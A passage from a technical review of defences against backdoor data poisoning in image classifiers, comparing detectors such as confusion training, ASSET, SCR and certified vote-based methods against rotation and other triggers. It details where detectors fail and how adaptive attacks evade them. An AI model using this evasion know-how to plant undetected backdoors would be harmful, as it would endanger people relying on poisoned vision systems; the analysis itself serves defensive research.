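Other groups have found confusion training less reliable. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own detector and seven others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The tests used a ResNet-18 and 30 trusted images per class, and the results were averaged over ten runs. Confusion training found 80.27% of the poison samples on CIFAR-10, 61.95% on CIFAR-100 and 87.00% on Tiny ImageNet, with average false positive rates between 1.2% and 2.9%.

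In six of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset behind these averages, confusion training found no poison samples. In the other 24, it found 96% of them on average and never less than 77%. The six failures include Adap-Blend and BPP on CIFAR-10. BPP slightly reduces the number of colours in a picture.

Such all-or-nothing results are consistent with confusion training failing to identify the target class, which would leave every poison sample in place. Against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, it flagged 5.57% of the clean images and none of the poison samples, so it evidently misidentified the target class. Yang and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

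The small trusted set can't be the whole explanation. It had 300 images on CIFAR-10 (30 per class), but Qi and colleagues found 92.7% of the poison samples of Adap-Blend with only 250 trusted images and a lower poison rate. The settings may matter too, since Qi and colleagues tuned confusion training for their own experiments, and researchers who present a new detector have less reason to tune an old one well.

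Classes of unequal size could cause similar failures. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *RPP* that existing detectors do worse as the imbalance grows. On handwritten digits, the detection rate of Activation Clustering fell from 61.8% when the largest class was twice the size of the small ones to 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' use of statistics calculated over whole classes. Confusion training uses such statistics to find the target class, so it may share the weakness. Collections of road signs usually have classes of unequal size, unlike CIFAR-10.

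Yang and colleagues did not test rotation. The closest trigger they tested was WaNet's warp, which also moves pixels without adding a pattern. Confusion training found 96.84% of the warped samples on CIFAR-10 and 99.60% on Tiny ImageNet, but none on CIFAR-100. Because results for one geometric trigger varied this much between datasets, the 83.6% for rotation is weak evidence of how well confusion training would work on traffic signs or faces.

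## Which other detectors separate poison from clean samples, and how do they compare?

ASSET is the detector most similar to confusion training. It trains a network to favor no class on clean images and to respond strongly to poison samples. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report that it found an average of 95.8% of the poison samples over seven attacks, compared with 83.5% for confusion training. Confusion training did better on WaNet's warp, the only geometric trigger among the seven. SCR, a detector from 2026, found at least 99.6% of the warped samples on three datasets. There is much less evidence on rotation; apart from the single test of confusion training, the only known result is for IBD-PSC, a run-time detector that catches BATT.

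### Cancelling out the clean samples

ASSET needs a small base set of trusted images, but not their labels. It measures how decided a network is about an image by the variance of the class scores:

$$V(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(f_c(x;\theta)-\bar f(x;\theta)\right)^2$$

Here $f_c$ is the score for class $c$, $\bar f$ is the average score and $C$ is the number of classes. Scores of 6, 0 and 0 have a variance of 8, while scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of zero because no class scores higher than another.

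With $D_b$ for the base set and $\tilde D$ for the suspect data, the basic method looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}V(x;\theta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{x\in\tilde D}V(x;\theta)$$

The defender alternates between lowering the variance on a batch of trusted images and raising it on a batch of suspect images. Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. The trusted set contains nothing like a poison sample, so only the second step affects the poison samples, and their variance grows. The defender flags the images with the highest variance.

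If the suspect data has labels, the second step instead raises the ordinary loss on those labels. With ten classes, clean images then have a loss of about 2.3, the same as if the network gave every class equal probability. Poison samples have a loss well above 2.3.

Confusion training teaches the network to give random wrong answers for clean images, then flags the samples with a low loss. ASSET instead teaches it to give no answer for clean images and flags the samples with a high loss. Pan and colleagues argue that confusion training fails if the trigger resembles the normal features of the target class, because the wrong labels then also disrupt the backdoor.

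### A second loop for small attacks

The basic method has trouble with small attacks. Its second step raises the average over the whole batch, so it has little effect on poison samples when a batch contains only one or two. Some triggers also take many rounds of training to learn, and by then a large network can memorise which images belong to which set, so clean suspect images have high values too.

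Pan and colleagues therefore apply the second step only to images that already look suspicious. To find these, they train an ordinary backdoored network on the suspect data and feed its outputs to a very small second network, which is trained to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones. Clean images appear in both sets, so the small network can't separate them well, and it outputs values close to 1 mainly for poison samples.

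With the BadNets patch at a poison rate of 5%, the basic method flagged 39.0% of the poison samples and 37.3% of the clean ones, hardly better than chance. Adding the extra loop raised the share of poison detected to 99.5%. At a poison rate of 20%, the basic method was already good enough, detecting 96.6% of the poison.

ASSET doesn't require the defender to know the poison rate. It sets aside the half of the images with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest and flags every image whose loss falls far outside that curve. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the data.

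### ASSET against confusion training

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and 1,000 trusted images. The table gives the detection rate, the false positive rate and the ASR after retraining on the remaining data, all in per cent. ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image. The last three attacks leave the labels correct.

| Attack and poison rate | ASR without defence | Confusion training, TPR / FPR | ASR after it | ASSET, TPR / FPR | ASR after it |
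|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 96.5 | 99.0 / 3.72 | 3.42 | 99.5 / 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Blended, 5% | 94.9 | 98.1 / 4.53 | 31.3 | 100 / 0.00 | 0.44 |
| WaNet, 10% | 99.4 | 95.8 / 2.64 | 0.53 | 90.7 / 8.09 | 1.89 |
| ISSBA, 1% | 92.6 | 96.6 / 4.37 | 1.12 | 95.6 / 0.36 | 1.55 |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 100 | 100 / 9.01 | 0.44 | 96.2 / 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Sleeper Agent, 1% | 76.7 | 95.2 / 5.44 | 2.16 | 96.6 / 0.39 | 1.14 |
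| Narcissus, 0.05% | 99.7 | 0.00 / 5.54 | 100 | 92.0 / 0.34 | 9.68 |

ASSET has a higher average detection rate than confusion training only because of its result on Narcissus, an attack whose trigger imitates the features of the target class. On the other six attacks, confusion training detected an average of 97.5% of the poison samples and ASSET detected 96.4%. ASSET is more consistently better at keeping clean images, with a lower false positive rate against every attack except WaNet.

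The Narcissus result is probably weak evidence about rotation. A tilted stop sign labelled "speed limit 20" doesn't look like a speed-limit sign, so the wrong labels in confusion training aren't especially likely to destroy the link between the tilted sign and that class.

The WaNet result is more relevant. ASSET missed more than twice as many warped samples as confusion training did, and it wrongly flagged about 3,600 clean images, compared with about 1,200 for confusion training. When Pan and colleagues planted four attacks in the same dataset, ASSET again found fewer of the warped samples, 86.8% compared with confusion training's 96.5%. They don't explain the difference, but their version of WaNet may have included extra warped images with correct labels, as the original attack does. These images count as clean, but ASSET would tend to flag them because the base set contains nothing like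 them.

Neither confusion training nor ASSET has a clear advantage when there is very little poison. With only 25 poison samples, confusion training missed one from BadNets and two from Blended, while ASSET missed none from BadNets and four from Blended. When half of the training set was poisoned, confusion training missed all 25,000 poison samples in each attack, while ASSET missed four from BadNets and eight from Blended. ASSET's advantage on such large attacks matters little here, because an attacker who needs only a handful of rotated signs has no reason to poison half of the data.

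ASSET was also faster than confusion training, taking 3,600 seconds on one graphics card compared with 6,300. Training the ordinary backdoored network took half of ASSET's time.

ASSET hasn't been tested on rotation or BATT. Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists if no clean sample looks like a poison sample. A sign tilted by 45 degrees nearly meets this condition, but one tilted by 15 degrees doesn't, because some clean signs lean that far and ASSET's trusted images have no labels that could expose a mismatch between a sign and its label. This suggests that ASSET would do better at steep angles, but there is no evidence that it would beat confusion training there.

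### Unlabelled data and pre-trained networks

Many developers now use self-supervised learning. A network first learns from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts, and the developer then trains only the last layer on a small labelled set. An attacker can poison the unlabelled images. ASSET can search these images for poison, but confusion training can't because it needs labels.

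Pan and colleagues tested three attacks on unlabelled CIFAR-10 data. ASSET found 95.0% of the poison samples on average, compared with 25.7% for the best of five adapted rival detectors. Two of the attacks were weak even without a defense, with an ASR below 20%. The third, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, had an ASR of over 80%. ASSET found 97.4% of its poison samples and reduced the ASR to 2.47%, while the best rival found 73.4% and reduced the ASR to 16.8%.

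In transfer learning, the developer takes a network that someone else has trained and adapts it to a new task. Clean and poison samples overlap more in the features of an adapted network than in those of a network trained from scratch, which makes detection harder. Averaged over four attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET detected 97.2% of poison samples and left an ASR of 9.55%. Confusion training detected 63.8% and left an ASR of 53.6%, largely because it missed every Blended sample when only the last layer was trained. On STL-10, confusion training detected 94.0% on average, so the failure isn't general. None of these attacks used a geometric trigger.

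### Getting trusted images out of a poisoned dataset

ASSET still found 98.2% of the BadNets samples in CIFAR-10 with only ten trusted images, one for each class. But the trusted images have to match the dataset. When Pan and colleagues used traffic signs as the base set for CIFAR-10, ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poison, because nothing cancelled out. The trusted images also have to be clean. One poison sample among 1,000 of them lowered the detection rate from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten made the detector ineffective.

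Someone who collects all their data from the web may have no trusted images. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) first tested whether people could pick out clean images. They gave 48 professional data labellers sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The labellers missed 10.8% of the poison samples that had both a trigger and a false label, the group that includes rotated signs. They missed more than 86% of the poison samples with correct labels, close to the rate expected from guessing.

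If an attack poisons only a few images, a defender who draws a small random sample will probably get none of them. If GTSRB contains four rotated stop signs, 1,000 images drawn at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one. With 20 rotated signs, the chance is about 40%. At a poison rate of 1%, the sample would contain about ten poisoned images, and a labeller with the measured error rate would leave about one of them in the sample.

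Meta-Sift automates the selection. It assumes that a model trained on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones, and looks for the split of the data that makes this effect as large as possible:

$$\max_{B}\sum_{i\notin B}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_B)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_B=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{j\in B}\ell(x_j,y_j;\theta)$$

The set $B$ is the part used for training and has the same number of images from each class. Trying every split is impossible, so Zeng and colleagues give each image a weight between 0 and 1. A small network calculates the weight from the image's loss, and both networks learn together in a single pass through the data. The defender repeats this five times, then crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images at random, averages their weights and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

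On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected as clean contained no poison in any of 12 attacks. The same was true of the attacks tested on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Five older selection methods were often worse than choosing at random. Meta-Sift's selection took about 500 seconds, less than a tenth of the time needed to train a full network. On GTSRB, it could pick about 4,000 clean signs from data with deliberately switched labels, but under the Narcissus attack its precision began to fall after about 2,000.

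The 12 attacks don't include rotation, BATT or WaNet. Meta-Sift should handle rotation fairly easily, though this is an inference from its mechanism. A tilted stop sign with a false label causes a high loss at any angle until the network learns the attacker's rule, and a single pass leaves little time to learn it. Clean signs that look wrong after a random rotation may also receive lower weights, but the defender needs only a small set of clean images. A greater concern is that the selected images may be unusually easy to classify and so represent the clean data poorly.

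Qi and colleagues say Meta-Sift could supply their reserved clean set, so a defender could in principle run confusion training without any trusted data.

### Comparing each image with clean ones

SCR, the detector of Yang and colleagues, goes back to post-hoc detection. After ordinary training, the defender extracts the features of each image. For a suspect image with features $h_i$, SCR then finds the mixture of trusted images of the same labelled class that comes closest to it, and subtracts that mixture:

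$$r_i = h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^{\text{ref}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ differ for each image. For a speed-limit sign in deep shade, most of the weight can go to shaded trusted signs, so little of the shade remains in the residual $r_i$. A trigger should remain, because no trusted image contains it.

SCR looks for a direction in which many residuals of one class are shifted together, because a large residual alone may only reflect natural variation that the 30 trusted images per class don't cover. It then examines only the classes whose shift is far stronger than is typical of the dataset, and flags the images in them that lie further along the shared direction than trusted images plausibly would.

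Yang and colleagues report that SCR has average detection rates of 99.71% on CIFAR-10, 99.87% on CIFAR-100 and 99.81% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates below 2%. Against WaNet, it found 99.92%, 99.60% and 99.70% of the poison samples on the same three datasets. SCR removed nothing from clean training sets, and it also worked with VGG-16, on which confusion training often failed. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets.

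If other groups can reproduce these results, good detection may not require interfering with training. But the results come from the team that designed SCR, and the tests were favourable in that poison samples made up at least about 9% of the target class in every attack. Twenty rotated stop signs in a GTSRB class of average size would make up about 2%, and four would make up 0.4%, which may be too few to produce a visible shared shift. SCR also assumes a single target class.

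The mechanism is promising for larger rotation attacks, though this is again an inference. A mixture of upright speed-limit signs can't reproduce a tilted stop sign, and in a single-class attack all the poison samples differ from that mixture in much the same way. In a multiple-class attack, the signs differ from one another and share only the tilt.

### Detectors that treat the trigger as a shortcut

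Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) observe in *FLARE* that many detectors assume a trigger is easier to learn than an image's normal content. These detectors derive several different signals of poisoning from the assumption.

One signal is the loss early in training. As *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes, poison samples often reach a low loss before clean ones do. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method, isolates the samples with the lowest early losses and later trains the network to unlearn them. In Pan and colleagues' tests, this signal found 85.4% of the BadNets samples but only 28.1% of the warped ones, and the ASR of WaNet stayed at 90.2%. Rotation attacks with few poison samples are probably no easier to detect this way, because the network trains on so few examples of the attacker's rule.

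Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that is enough to sustain the network's prediction, and flags the image if that part is unusually small. When the trigger is a yellow square, this part is little more than the square. A 45-degree rotation adds no such patch. The octagonal outline of a stop sign looks the same after a 45-degree turn, so the network has to detect the rotation from the lettering or the background, and the lettering also helps to identify an upright stop sign. The method would therefore probably miss many rotated signs.

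SCALE-UP checks images at run time by multiplying their pixel values and testing whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to for triggered images. Brightening an image doesn't change its angle, so a tilt might remain effective as a trigger more often than under STRIP, which blends in other pictures. The trigger could still fail if the brightening washes out the details that reveal the tilt.

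IBD-PSC scales the network's parameters instead of the pixels. It detected BATT, but BATT plants a strong backdoor. A backdoor planted with four rotated signs succeeds less often, and its predictions may be less stable when the parameters change, so IBD-PSC may be less likely to detect it.

Hou and colleagues tested the common assumption on BadNets and WaNet and found that it held for BadNets with a single target class. In all-to-all attacks, the network learned the trigger more slowly than the normal task, and its predictions depended on large areas of the image and changed when the image or the network's parameters changed. They also found that the layers where poison and clean samples separate differ between attacks, and that an all-to-all WaNet attack shows little separation in most layers.

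The FLARE detector uses all of the classifier's layers and needs no trusted images. It takes the most abnormal value from each feature map, joins these values into one vector per image and divides the dataset into two clusters. It labels as poison the cluster that stays together better as the required density increases, because poison samples share a trigger.

Hou and colleagues report that FLARE is effective against 22 attacks, including WaNet, at a poison rate of 10%. In Yang and colleagues' tests at poison rates of 1% to 5%, FLARE found at most 1.4% of the warped samples. The lower poison rate can't fully explain the difference, since FLARE found 97.8% of the Blended samples on CIFAR-10 at 1%.

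### Results on geometric triggers

The table lists the known results on geometric triggers. Each pair of numbers gives the detection rate and the false positive rate, in per cent. The WaNet results for SCR, AGPD, PSBD and FLARE come from Yang and colleagues and are for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in that order. AGPD examines gradients, which describe how a sample's loss responds to changes inside the network, and PSBD switches off random parts of the network and measures how predictions shift. "Not checked" means the original publication may contain a test. The last column is inference except where a test exists.

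| Detector | What it inspects | Rotation or BATT | WaNet | Prospects against rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | Training data | Rotation: 83.6 / 2.8 | CIFAR-10: 95.8 / 2.64 to 96.84 / 3.16; CIFAR-100: 0 / 3.82 | Tested once |
| ASSET | Training data | Not tested | CIFAR-10: 90.7 / 8.09 | Better at steep angles |
| Meta-Sift | Training data, to select clean images | Not in the main tests | Not in the main tests | Good, because the labels are false |
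| SCR | Training data | Not in the main tests | 99.92 / 1.37; 99.60 / 0.13; 99.70 / 0.01 | Good, except for very small attacks |
| AGPD | Training data | Not checked | 99.24 / 0.03; 100 / 0.13; 83.40 / 0.03 | Unclear |
| PSBD | Training data | Not checked | 98.96 / 22.69; 56.40 / 8.09; 4.30 / 1.97 | Unclear |
| FLARE | Training data | Not in the main tests | 1.40 / 9.32; 0 / 1.02; 0.10 / 0.15 | Doubtful for small attacks |
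| ABL's early loss | Training data | Not checked | CIFAR-10: 28.1 / 13.5 | Poor |
| Cognitive Distillation | Training data | Not checked | Not checked | Poor |
| SCALE-UP | Inputs at run time | Not checked | Not checked | Uncertain |
| IBD-PSC | Inputs at run time | BATT: AUROC 0.999 | Not checked | Good for strong backdoors |

The best confirmed of these results on CIFAR-10 is confusion training's against WaNet, for which three groups measured detection rates between 95.8% and 96.84%. For most of the other detectors, the figure comes from a single group. Results can also depend heavily on the dataset, as with PSBD's fall from 98.96% to 4.30%.

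WaNet is also an imperfect substitute for rotation, because its slight warp leaves a sign upright. A detector could find warped samples from the fine traces warping leaves in the pixels and still miss a rotated sign.

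## What can a detector of poisoned samples not guarantee?

A detector can't guarantee that it has found every poison sample, or that every sample it flags is poison. Confusion training and similar methods work only if the trusted images match the suspect data, the backdoor survives when the model loses the normal task, and poison samples differ from clean ones. When one group tested confusion training on classes of very unequal size, it found fewer than 4% of the poison samples on average. Certified defences offer a guarantee against any trigger, including rotation, but only for small numbers of poison samples, and they reduce accuracy a lot. On German traffic signs, one such method protects at least half of the test images against 20 added images, with a clean accuracy of 89.2%.

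### Trusted images that don't match the data

Confusion training treats the reserved clean set as representative of clean data. In the ASSET tests, detection collapsed when the reserved set contained ten poison samples or came from a different dataset. A less obvious mismatch can also weaken detection.

RPP, a detector by Lin and colleagues, trains an ordinary network on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. Predictions for triggered images tend to change less, so the defender flags images whose predictions change less than those for nearly all the trusted images. Lin and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is an error rate chosen by the defender and $n$ is the number of trusted images. With their settings of 5% and 100 images, the limit is about 6%, but the rates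 they measured on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%.

The proof assumes that the trusted images and the clean suspect images come from the same distribution. The photographs themselves may well do so, but the network was trained only on the suspect ones. A network's predictions are usually more stable on images it was trained on, so clean suspect images could look poisoned compared with the trusted ones. This explanation is likely but has not been tested.

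Lin and colleagues also measured how unequal class sizes affect confusion training. They cut nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to the same smaller size and used the remaining large class as the target. The table gives detection rates and false positive rates in per cent when the large class was twice and 100 times the size of each of the others. The averages cover the detection rates for ten attacks.

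| Detector | BadNets, 2:1 | BadNets, 100:1 | WaNet, 2:1 | WaNet, 100:1 | Average, 2:1 | Average, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 75.1 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 14.0 | 92.5 / 15.7 | 21.6 / 5.2 | 74.8 | 3.7 |
| ASSET | 53.3 / 31.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 81.1 / 16.4 | 13.3 / 5.8 | 62.2 | 8.0 |
| RPP | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 90.6 / 8.8 | 70.3 / 24.9 | 91.2 | 71.3 |

Confusion training could have failed here by picking the wrong target class, but the BadNets result at 100:1 suggests that something else also went wrong. The nine small classes hold only about 8% of the images, and the detector flagged 14.0% of the clean images, so some of the clean images it flagged must have come from the target class. So in at least one run, the network apparently still fitted clean images of the target class but no longer fitted the poisoned images.

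These figures come from the designers of a rival detector, who used the recommended settings and didn't tune the older methods for unequal classes. Even at 2:1, confusion training found only 75.1% of the BadNets samples, compared with 100% in Qi and colleagues' tests, so class sizes are probably not the only difference. GTSRB also has classes of unequal size, and Qi and colleagues found at least 94.2% of the poison samples there, so moderate imbalance evidently doesn't always prevent detection.

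### A backdoor that depends on the normal task

Confusion training also works only if the network can still fit the poison samples after it has stopped recognising clean images. An attacker can try to prevent this by making the backdoor rely on the features the network uses for its normal task, so that the wrong labels used in confusion training damage the backdoor as well.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that confusion training found most of the poison samples of BadNets and Adap-Patch but could not effectively detect those of a newer attack called Grond. The paper's explanation is that the wrong labels also corrupt the features on which Grond's backdoor depends. Tests by Pan and colleagues showed that Narcissus, whose trigger imitates the target class, is also hard to detect. Lin and colleagues measured a detection rate of only 10.6% against it at a class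 ratio of 2:1.

These results count against Qi and colleagues' claim that the premise of their method is "arguably more fundamental" than those of earlier detectors. They argue that a successful backdoor needs poison samples that a network can fit. That is true of ordinary training, but the network may not be able to fit them once it has lost the normal task. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the network still being able to do so. They tested an all-to-all attack to probe this dependence, and the detection rate was above 80%. They also note that their method has no certified guarantee and that their analysis may help others design stronger attacks.

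Researchers have also tried adaptive attacks on related defences. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that relies on networks learning poison samples faster than clean ones. The defence adds a separate branch to absorb what the network learns early. An attacker who knows this can try to make the network learn the poison samples more slowly, so that the main branch absorbs the backdoor instead. In a test on CIFAR-10, such an attack planted a backdoor with an ASR of 99.99%, so slowing the learning needn't weaken the backdoor.

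RPP relies on the classifier's predictions for triggered images staying the same when noise is added. Lin and colleagues tested it against a weaker trigger, with a poison rate of 10% to compensate. RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned samples when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others. Against a second attack, which mixed true and false labels, the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 59.7% over the same range of class imbalance. Lin and colleagues say they don't claim robustness against every adaptive attack.

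In both of these 2026 studies, the designers of the defence also devised the attacks on it. Someone trying to break a defence will usually search harder for weaknesses, so Grond is probably the more demanding test.

### A tilted sign with the wrong label

Qi and colleagues also assume that poison samples deviate from the distribution of clean data. A stop sign with a yellow square on it fits this assumption, because ordinary photographs contain no such squares. A tilted stop sign fits it less clearly, because a clean dataset may also contain a few, since posts bend and people hold cameras crookedly.

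A clean dataset should hardly ever contain a tilted stop sign labeled "speed limit 20". The image itself may be normal, with only the label making the sample poisoned. Rotation therefore fits the assumption only if "the distribution" means the distribution of image-label pairs.

Confusion training can flag innocent tilted images as poison if the trusted set contains only upright signs. The wrong labels then never contradict what the network has learned about tilted signs, so it can keep the attacker's rule, as the defender wants. But it can also keep correct rules about tilted signs if the suspect data contains enough of them. For example, a crooked camera might have produced 50 correctly labelled photographs of tilted yield signs. If the network still predicts "yield" for them, they look like poison.

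Searching for the target class gives some protection, but 50 tilted yield signs could form the kind of distinct group that makes a class suspect.

A detector cannot guarantee that clean images of the target class will be kept if they happen to be tilted. A correctly labelled "speed limit 20" sign that leans at the trigger angle gets the same prediction as a poison sample, so the defender removes it. Few road signs are lost this way. If natural tilts have a spread of 5 degrees, as in the earlier model, only about one sign in a GTSRB class of average size leans 15 degrees or more in the attacker's direction. The loss could be much larger for photographs of aircraft, which bank and climb.

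Adding tilted signs to the trusted set would help keep the detector from flagging clean tilted signs, but it would also make the poisoned ones harder to find. ASSET has a similar problem. Without tilted images in its base set, it can't cancel out the response to clean tilted images, but with many of them, it may also cancel out the response to the poisoned ones.

A person can often look at the flagged images and tell whether they are poisoned, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit 20" is plainly wrong. Inspection wouldn't help if the attacker added only tilted speed-limit signs with their correct labels, because each would be an ordinary photograph. Wu and colleagues didn't test such an attack. It would probably need more images than one with false labels, as clean-label attacks usually do.

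### When the trigger is a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the same idea by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and leaving the labels unchanged. A network trained on this data tended to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and the researchers ask whether a detector should flag them at all.

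An attacker may not need to change the training data, because some features that already occur in it are backdoors by most definitions. In ImageNet, tennis balls are so closely tied to the class "tennis ball" that adding one to another picture can change the network's prediction. Antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where they make a prediction of "deer" more likely.

From these examples, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude, without a formal proof, that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless one makes assumptions about the structure of the data. This implies that every detector must assume something about clean data or about the attack, and will fail when that assumption is false.

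Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a tilt of 45 degrees. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. The output measures how strongly the network favours the image's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

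$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If there are $p$ poison samples and each training run uses a share $\alpha$ of the data, the assumption is

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \;\geq\; \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for some $\delta > 0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ images. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's own purpose. A successful trigger must change the network's answers a great deal, and if some natural feature changed them more, it would make a better trigger. A defender would then have no reason to remove the planted feature rather than the natural one.

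To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they approximate the network's output on each image as a weighted sum over the training images used. They prove that the poison samples are then the unique solution to an optimisation problem if the trigger's lead is large enough:

$$\delta > 2pC\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of the approximation, $n$ is the number of training images and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With 750 poison samples among 50,000 images, the right-hand side is about 22,000 times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the approximation would have to be extremely accurate unless $C$ is tiny. A defender who doesn't know $p$ or $C$ can't check the condition. The optimisation problem is also too hard to solve exactly, so the practical detector uses an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

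The detector still did well in eight settings on CIFAR-10, with false and true labels and poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. After the defender removed the highest-scoring images, retrained networks classified between 83.1% and 85.1% of triggered images correctly, compared with between 10.7% and 75.6% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. But each setting required training 100,000 networks, whereas confusion training takes about twice as much computation as training one.

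The assumption failed at first in one setting, where 5% of the images were poison. Training sets made from half of the data already contained so many poison samples that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the estimated strengths separated poison from clean samples almost perfectly.

Rotation looks like a strong feature when there are few poison samples. In the single-class attack at 45 degrees, the first four rotated stop signs produced an ASR of 69.25%, or about 17 percentage points each if the rate without poison was near zero. The next six added about 1.6 points each. A detector of strong features might therefore flag a very small rotation attack, but it would have to distinguish the attack from other rare features, because four correctly labelled photographs of an unusual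 sign could have just as strong an effect.

### Would knowing the clean data be enough?

A search found no direct replies to Khaddaj and colleagues. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that having information about the data from a trusted set is not enough for a detector that has to work against every possible attack. This limits the natural objection to Khaddaj and colleagues that proactive detectors do have such information.

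They consider a defender who must decide whether a dataset contains a backdoor. The defender has the whole dataset and even knows the exact distribution of clean samples, which is more than any trusted set could provide. If there are infinitely many possible samples, then for any detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible samples $|\mathcal{X}|$ is finite but large, an error probability of at most $\alpha$ against every attack requires a dataset of roughly

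$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the required number of images has about 3,700 digits.

The theorem concerns whole datasets, but it also limits detectors of individual samples. A detector that always flagged at least one poisoned sample in a poisoned dataset and nothing in a clean one would also show whether a dataset was poisoned.

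The result is less discouraging than the number suggests, because it allows any distributions, including random pixels that look nothing like photographs. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and that it is always possible in their setting if clean and poison samples never overlap. A stop sign tilted by 45 degrees and labelled "speed limit 20" comes close to meeting that condition, but a correctly labelled tilted sign doesn't.

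Pichler and colleagues also criticise the way researchers test detectors. Almost all the studies they looked at used only backdoored models and didn't report how often the detector raises an alarm over a clean one. Qi and colleagues do report false alarms. When they ran confusion training on GTSRB without any poison, it flagged 3.3% of the images, or about 1,300 signs. A developer therefore can't conclude from a list of flagged images that anyone has attacked the dataset.

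### Letting many networks vote

Certified defences limit how much effect a given number of poisoned samples can have, without needing to find those samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each, and classifies each new image by a vote among the networks.

A fixed rule assigns each training image to a part using only the image itself, for example the sum of its pixel values. Adding an image therefore changes only one part. Since each network depends only on its own part, one added image can change at most one vote, and 20 added images can change at most 20.

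If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, its victory is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed images. The division by two is there because a changed vote can both take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the class with the lower number.

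Suppose 50 networks classify an upright stop sign, and 36 vote for "stop", 8 for "speed limit 20" and 6 for other classes. Suppose also that "speed limit 20" would win a tie with "stop" because it has the lower class number. The formula gives 13.5, rounded down to 13. If an attacker's 13 images changed 13 votes from "stop" to "speed limit 20", "stop" would still win by 23 to 21. With 14 images, the attacker could tie the vote at 22 and win.

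This calculation is the same whether the poison samples carry a yellow square or a rotation, and whether their labels are true or false. Levine and Feizi count an altered image as two changes, one image removed and one added. The attacker that Wu and colleagues describe adds rotated signs and leaves the original images alone, so each poison sample counts as one change.

The guarantee applies separately to each test image, and for a rotation backdoor the relevant image is the tilted sign. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers a trigger only if the trigger doesn't already fool the networks without any poison. Engstrom and colleagues showed that tilting can do that. Suppose the same 50 networks give a tilted stop sign 24 votes for "stop" and 14 for "speed limit 20". The answer is then safe against only four added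 images, the number used in Wu and colleagues' smallest attack. If "speed limit 20" already wins on clean data, the guarantee only means that a limited number of added images can't change that wrong answer.

Rotation augmentation should help, because it makes networks more accurate on tilted signs, which widens the margin. The guarantee still holds as long as each network's training depends only on its own part of the data. Nobody seems to have measured certified accuracy on rotated test images, so a developer would have to calculate the margins at each angle.

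### What the guarantee costs

With the data split into 50 parts, each GTSRB network trains on only about 784 signs, or roughly 18 per class. The table gives the number of added or removed images that the method tolerates for at least half of the test images, counting only those it classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Networks | Changes tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
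| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
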